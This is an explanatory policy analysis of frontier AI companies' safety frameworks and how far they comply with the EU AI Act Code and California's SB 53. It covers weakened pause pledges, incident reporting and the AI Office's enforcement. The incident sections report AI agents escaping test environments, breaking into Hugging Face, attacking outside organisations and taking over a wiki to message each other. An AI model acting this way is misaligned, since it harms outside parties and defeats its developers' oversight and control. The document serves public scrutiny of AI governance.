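All seven companies publish a framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had produced fuller versions as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The institute's Index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

| Company | Published framework | Points from the July 2026 Index |
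|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework | Comparatively detailed, with commitments to outside audits; relies on qualitative thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Now covers manipulation, misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and internal use; unclear who could halt a release without the executives |
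| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | More detail on identifying risks and on how harm could occur; needs an auditing mechanism |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Thresholds not tied to release decisions; no data on whether models can do AI research |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Not covered |

The reviewers urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. All of these companies except Meta promised the EU measurable thresholds, because the safety chapter requires measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks.

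The companies may still comply, because a threshold can be measurable without containing a number. For example, an experiment can test whether a model lets novices do something dangerous that they could not do before. The companies may also have published less exact versions than they sent the AI Office, perhaps to avoid the bad publicity Campos describes. On the published evidence, though, this is the clearest gap between what the signatories promised and what they have produced.

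The criticisms of decision-making are less damaging. The chapter does not give safety staff a veto, so OpenAI's executives can overrule their advisory group without obviously breaking the Code, as long as the risks really are acceptable by the company's own criteria.

xAI fits the chapter worst. Besides the thresholds that bind nobody, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and a company without one could hardly carry out the testing, monitoring and reporting that xAI signed up for. xAI could have corrected the picture by answering the institute's survey.

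### California's law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It applies whether or not a company signed the EU Code. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this law.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so its improvement can't be credited to the Code. The AI Act may have contributed, since it binds Meta too. A signatory's improvement is just as hard to attribute, because California's SB 53, the Act and the Code all pushed companies in the same direction within about a year. If anything, SB 53 is the more likely cause of the improvements that outsiders can see, because it requires companies to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code mostly requires companies to send them to the AI Office.

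Google DeepMind's new section on manipulation is the change most likely to have resulted from the Code. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not include manipulation in its list of catastrophic risks, which covers weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, and loss of control. Google DeepMind added the section in September 2025, within two months of Google's decision to sign. It could have done so for its own reasons, and one section of one framework is not much evidence of the Code's effect.

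### Weaker promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

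A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous models, built by less careful people. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. But all of this support is conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and none of the three companies has offered to stop first.

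That argument is hard to reconcile with the safety chapter. Under Commitment 4, a signatory may proceed only if the risks of its own model are acceptable, and a model does not become less dangerous because a competitor has built a similar one. The Code largely lets each company define "acceptable", so a company can get around this requirement by changing its definition. It would then have to send the AI Office the revised framework and justify the new threshold. The three signatories should therefore have explained their changes to the AI Office. Whether the office objected is not public.

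Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest overall score, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts, because businesses that use an open-weight model can add their own safety controls. These are fair reasons to discount a grade slightly. They matter less for the pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

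Meta, which did not sign the Code, weakened its pledge, and so did the three signatories, so signing does not distinguish the companies here. The institute did not list xAI, but xAI had little to weaken because its thresholds were already non-binding.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's record on incident reporting is patchy. Unlike a pledge to pause, incident reporting can be checked against what a company has already done.

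| OpenAI incident | When it happened | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | May 2026 | Outside researchers described it in September | No |
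| Models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models | July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Yes |

Anthropic had a similar problem. Its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, which Anthropic disclosed.

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office as well as to the public. This counts against the complaint that the EU learned of the breach only from a company blog post.

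It also suggests that European rules had some effect, because American law may not have required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of their four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The paper concludes that the breach arguably did not qualify. However, the European duty to report comes from the Act, so Meta would have had the same duty. The Code adds the five-day deadline.

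The other two cases are worse for OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the Commission knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it may not have had an incident to report.

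Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had said on 7 September that the Commission had received a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier is the better source because he is a named official speaking on the record. However, he would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything in public. The incident happened in spring, so if OpenAI sent the report in September, it could easily have been late.

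It is unclear whether the Code set any deadline for reporting the incident. The agents posted about 18,000 messages over two months, but they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web observed that the Code ties its deadlines to particular kinds of damage, so there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model behaves in unintended ways without consequences. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Code's wording allows that interpretation, but a company that wanted the regulator to understand its models would presumably report losing control of thousands of agents without being asked.

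OpenAI also seems to have been slow to set up procedures after signing the Code. Three months after the Code took effect for signatories, the institute's evidence sheet *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. In July 2026, the institute's reviewers were still asking OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting in mid-September, more than a year after signing, and disclosed further cases of misalignment at the same time. It had called for the industry to agree on standards for such reports. OpenAI may have had an unpublished procedure before September, and it did report the Hugging Face incident.

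At the end of July, just before enforcement began and about ten days after its admission about Hugging Face, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covers this account. The account is useful for showing what OpenAI thinks the Code demands, but it is the company's own description of its compliance.

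### The Commission's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

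Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission had asked companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These topics closely match the safety chapter. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

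Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

In October, the Commission went further and demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting, states that the AI Office made the demand because it considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

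*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions may have been part of the October requests or of a follow-up.

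On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

None of this reporting names Meta or xAI as the target of a request or an investigation. Meta's absence is slightly surprising, because the Commission had said that non-signatories could expect more requests than signatories. Meta may well have received one in August, when the Commission named no companies. The scrutiny of two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't show that they behave worse than Meta or xAI. Both build some of the most capable models, and both disclosed break-ins that a less open company might have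 kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena note that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

### Why a request is not a finding of breach

A request for information is the lowest of the AI Office's formal powers, which Christoph (2026) sets out in order in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access that can extend to the source code. Article 93 lets it require changes to a model or, at the extreme, its withdrawal from the market. Article 101 covers fines. A company can also end a case early by offering commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding.

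The AI Office can send a request as part of routine supervision, without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. The October requests were plainly not routine, but they show only that the AI Office wanted more information.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. In The Next Web's view, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have contested the Act's reach on similar grounds. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

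The Code is clearer on this point than the Act. Commitment 4 covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a signatory that runs a model in a poorly isolated test environment may breach the Code without breaking the law. But the Commission can fine a company only under the Act. The wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents all began before August 2026, during the year in which the Commission had promised signatories some patience.

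### How much the AI Office can check

The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a policy nonprofit, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to assess frontier models. The Commission has been hiring, and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed to support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

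A small team can check whether a framework's thresholds are measurable and whether a Model Report follows its framework. If it has access to the model, it can also rerun a few important tests. It would have much more trouble establishing how much computing power a company used, whether the company left out an unflattering test result, or whether its agents did something that nobody has reported; outside researchers, not the AI Office, found the German wiki.

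In November a group of nonprofits, including Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In the open letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up the requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. The AI Office has set up a whistleblower channel, which may help uncover incidents that companies choose not to report.

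Access to the models would be most useful for checking the test results. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had held several meetings with officials but made no similar offer. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access from any provider, including Meta.
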